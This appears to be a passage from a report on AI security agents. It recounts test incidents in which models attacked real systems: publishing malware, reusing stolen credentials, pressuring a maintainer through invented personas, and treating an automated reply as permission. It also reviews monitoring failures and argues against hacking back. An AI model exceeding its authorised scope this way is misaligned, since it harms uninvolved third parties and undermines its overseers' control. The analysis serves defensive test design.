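- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further. Its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that the internet was simulated.
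- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. The isolation failed first, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to catch it. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic calls this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is a fair description of the model that stopped once it learned its belief was false, but it is rather lenient on Opus 4.7.

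The rate of six runs in 141,006 doesn't show how often a model with a live internet connection would attack strangers, because the review covered runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and Anthropic doesn't report in how many it did.

Google's Gemini went wrong in the same way in May, also in a test by Irregular. It had permission to retrieve information from fictional companies, but it also had internet access by mistake. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies, which nobody has named. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that one of them had the same name as a fictional target.

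Google says that Gemini stopped each time and did no harm. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports the company's view that it didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked. But Gemini had already entered systems without permission when it stopped, so stopping could only limit the damage. The article also says that Claude, unlike Gemini, did not stop, although Anthropic's research model did.

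The same set-up error affected tests of models from Meta and OpenAI. Testers should never give a fictional company the same name as a real one, and they should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the agent starts.

### When the internet connection was deliberate

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. OpenAI (2026), whose GPT‑5.6 Sol was one of the models, explains that the prompt listed the simulated networks in scope and several systems out of scope. The prompt did not specify what the agents could use the internet for.

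AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left instructions that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases it was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

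GPT‑5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's, out of 43, or about one in five. Some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and another set of 43 might give a very different figure.

AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, and that limit held, but it had not limited what they could do to everyone else. It also had no live monitor for the test. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI then stopped everything within about an hour. Some prompts had misled the agent into treating the task as impossible within the scope. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so better prompts alone would not have prevented it.

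### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra for similar behaviour, again with OpenAI's filters off, in a simulation where the developers, code projects and internet were fake. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs. GPT‑5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT‑5.5 in none, though AISI ran fewer tests on GPT‑5.5.

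AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still completed some attacks on the simulated internet. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra's reasoning sometimes identified an action as out of scope but justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

Astra also often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The test design is partly to blame, since a human tester who got that reply from a client might also go ahead. A harness should refuse such requests until a named contact has approved them.

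The main uncertainty is whether Astra would have done the same to real targets. It may have noticed that the environment was fake and treated the attack as part of a game, but AISI considers it possible that the model would try the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT‑6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its scope and authorisation.

Lack of skill no longer limits Astra much. In December, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT‑6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT‑6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT‑5.6 Sol never did. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT‑6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT‑6 Astra, according to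 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

The conditions favoured the attacker. The models had no safeguards, the network lacked the latest patches and one important Windows protection, and no SOC was monitoring it. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had disabled internet access this time, so the error affected only the simulation. But specialists who had just been through the July incident still misconfigured a network boundary, and an ordinary company that pays $168 a run for an agent may not do better.

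### What carries over to other security agents

In most of these cases, a general frontier model was being tested with its developer's safeguards reduced and had been told to attack. None involved a deployed defensive agent or a small specialised model such as Foundation-Sec. We can therefore infer very little from the percentages about how often a SOC's agent would exceed its authority. A read-only agent such as the university's Companion couldn't have taken most of these actions.

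The evidence is more relevant to penetration-testing agents. They are also instructed to attack, and they often need internet access and a permissive model such as GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. A commercial test could easily have the same conditions as AISI's 122 runs, except for the number of runs.

Some of the causes could also arise in defence. An investigation can be impossible to finish, for instance because the logs no longer exist. If the harness accepts only "attack" or "harmless" as an answer, the agent has a reason to keep searching in places it should not search. It should be able to report that the evidence is insufficient and stop. A SOC also needs to decide who can act on a warning about its agent, because a stop control doesn't help if the person on call thinks the run can continue.

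A defensive agent normally works on computers its organisation owns, so a mistake about scope is less likely to be a crime. That changes if the agent follows an attacker onto computers outside the organisation's network.

### Striking back

Suppose Dana's employer sees payroll files leaving for a server abroad. An agent with offensive tools might break into that server within minutes and delete the stolen files. The police would probably take weeks, and by then the thief could have sold the files. Supporters of "hacking back" in this way also argue that criminals attack companies freely because they risk little.

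The argument from speed is the better of the two, but it is strongest for actions inside the company's own network. Cutting the connection to the foreign server is just as fast as attacking the server, and needs nobody else's permission. Deleting the stolen files helps only if the thief has no other copy, which the company can't know.

Retaliation can deter attackers only if it hits the right people. The Hugging Face attack shows how hard that is, because the agents worked partly through the Modal customer's application and somebody else's account on another service. If Hugging Face had struck back at those, it would have harmed two more victims. There was also no criminal to deter, because OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible.

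The harm to third parties could be much worse than a lost account. The foreign server might belong to a hospital that doesn't know the thief is using it. The earlier threshold for acting without approval, *C* / (*C* + *D*), is a poor guide because *C* would fall on a stranger who had no say in the decision. The conflict could also escalate. The thief may retaliate, and if the server belongs to a foreign government, that government may blame the company's country. Two automated systems could exchange several rounds of attacks before anyone on either side understood what had started them.

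The law mostly bars private companies from breaking into an attacker's computer, because neither the US nor the UK statute has an exception for victims. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have allowed companies to do so in limited cases after notifying the FBI, but neither version passed.

States have powers that companies lack. In 2021, the FBI got a court's permission to remove attackers' tools from hundreds of mail servers in the US without asking the owners beforehand. Intelligence agencies and armed forces can operate abroad under their own countries' laws, and international law allows a state to take proportionate countermeasures against another state that has wronged it. States can misidentify an attacker too, and their mistakes are more likely to start a conflict. But they have better intelligence than companies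 do, as well as diplomatic channels and someone who answers for the decision.

A company can still do a good deal without leaving its own network. Its agent can block the foreign server, place decoy files where the intruder will find them, and preserve the evidence. An analyst can then ask the hosting company to shut the server down, or a lawyer can ask a court to order it, as Microsoft has done many times against people who control hijacked computers.
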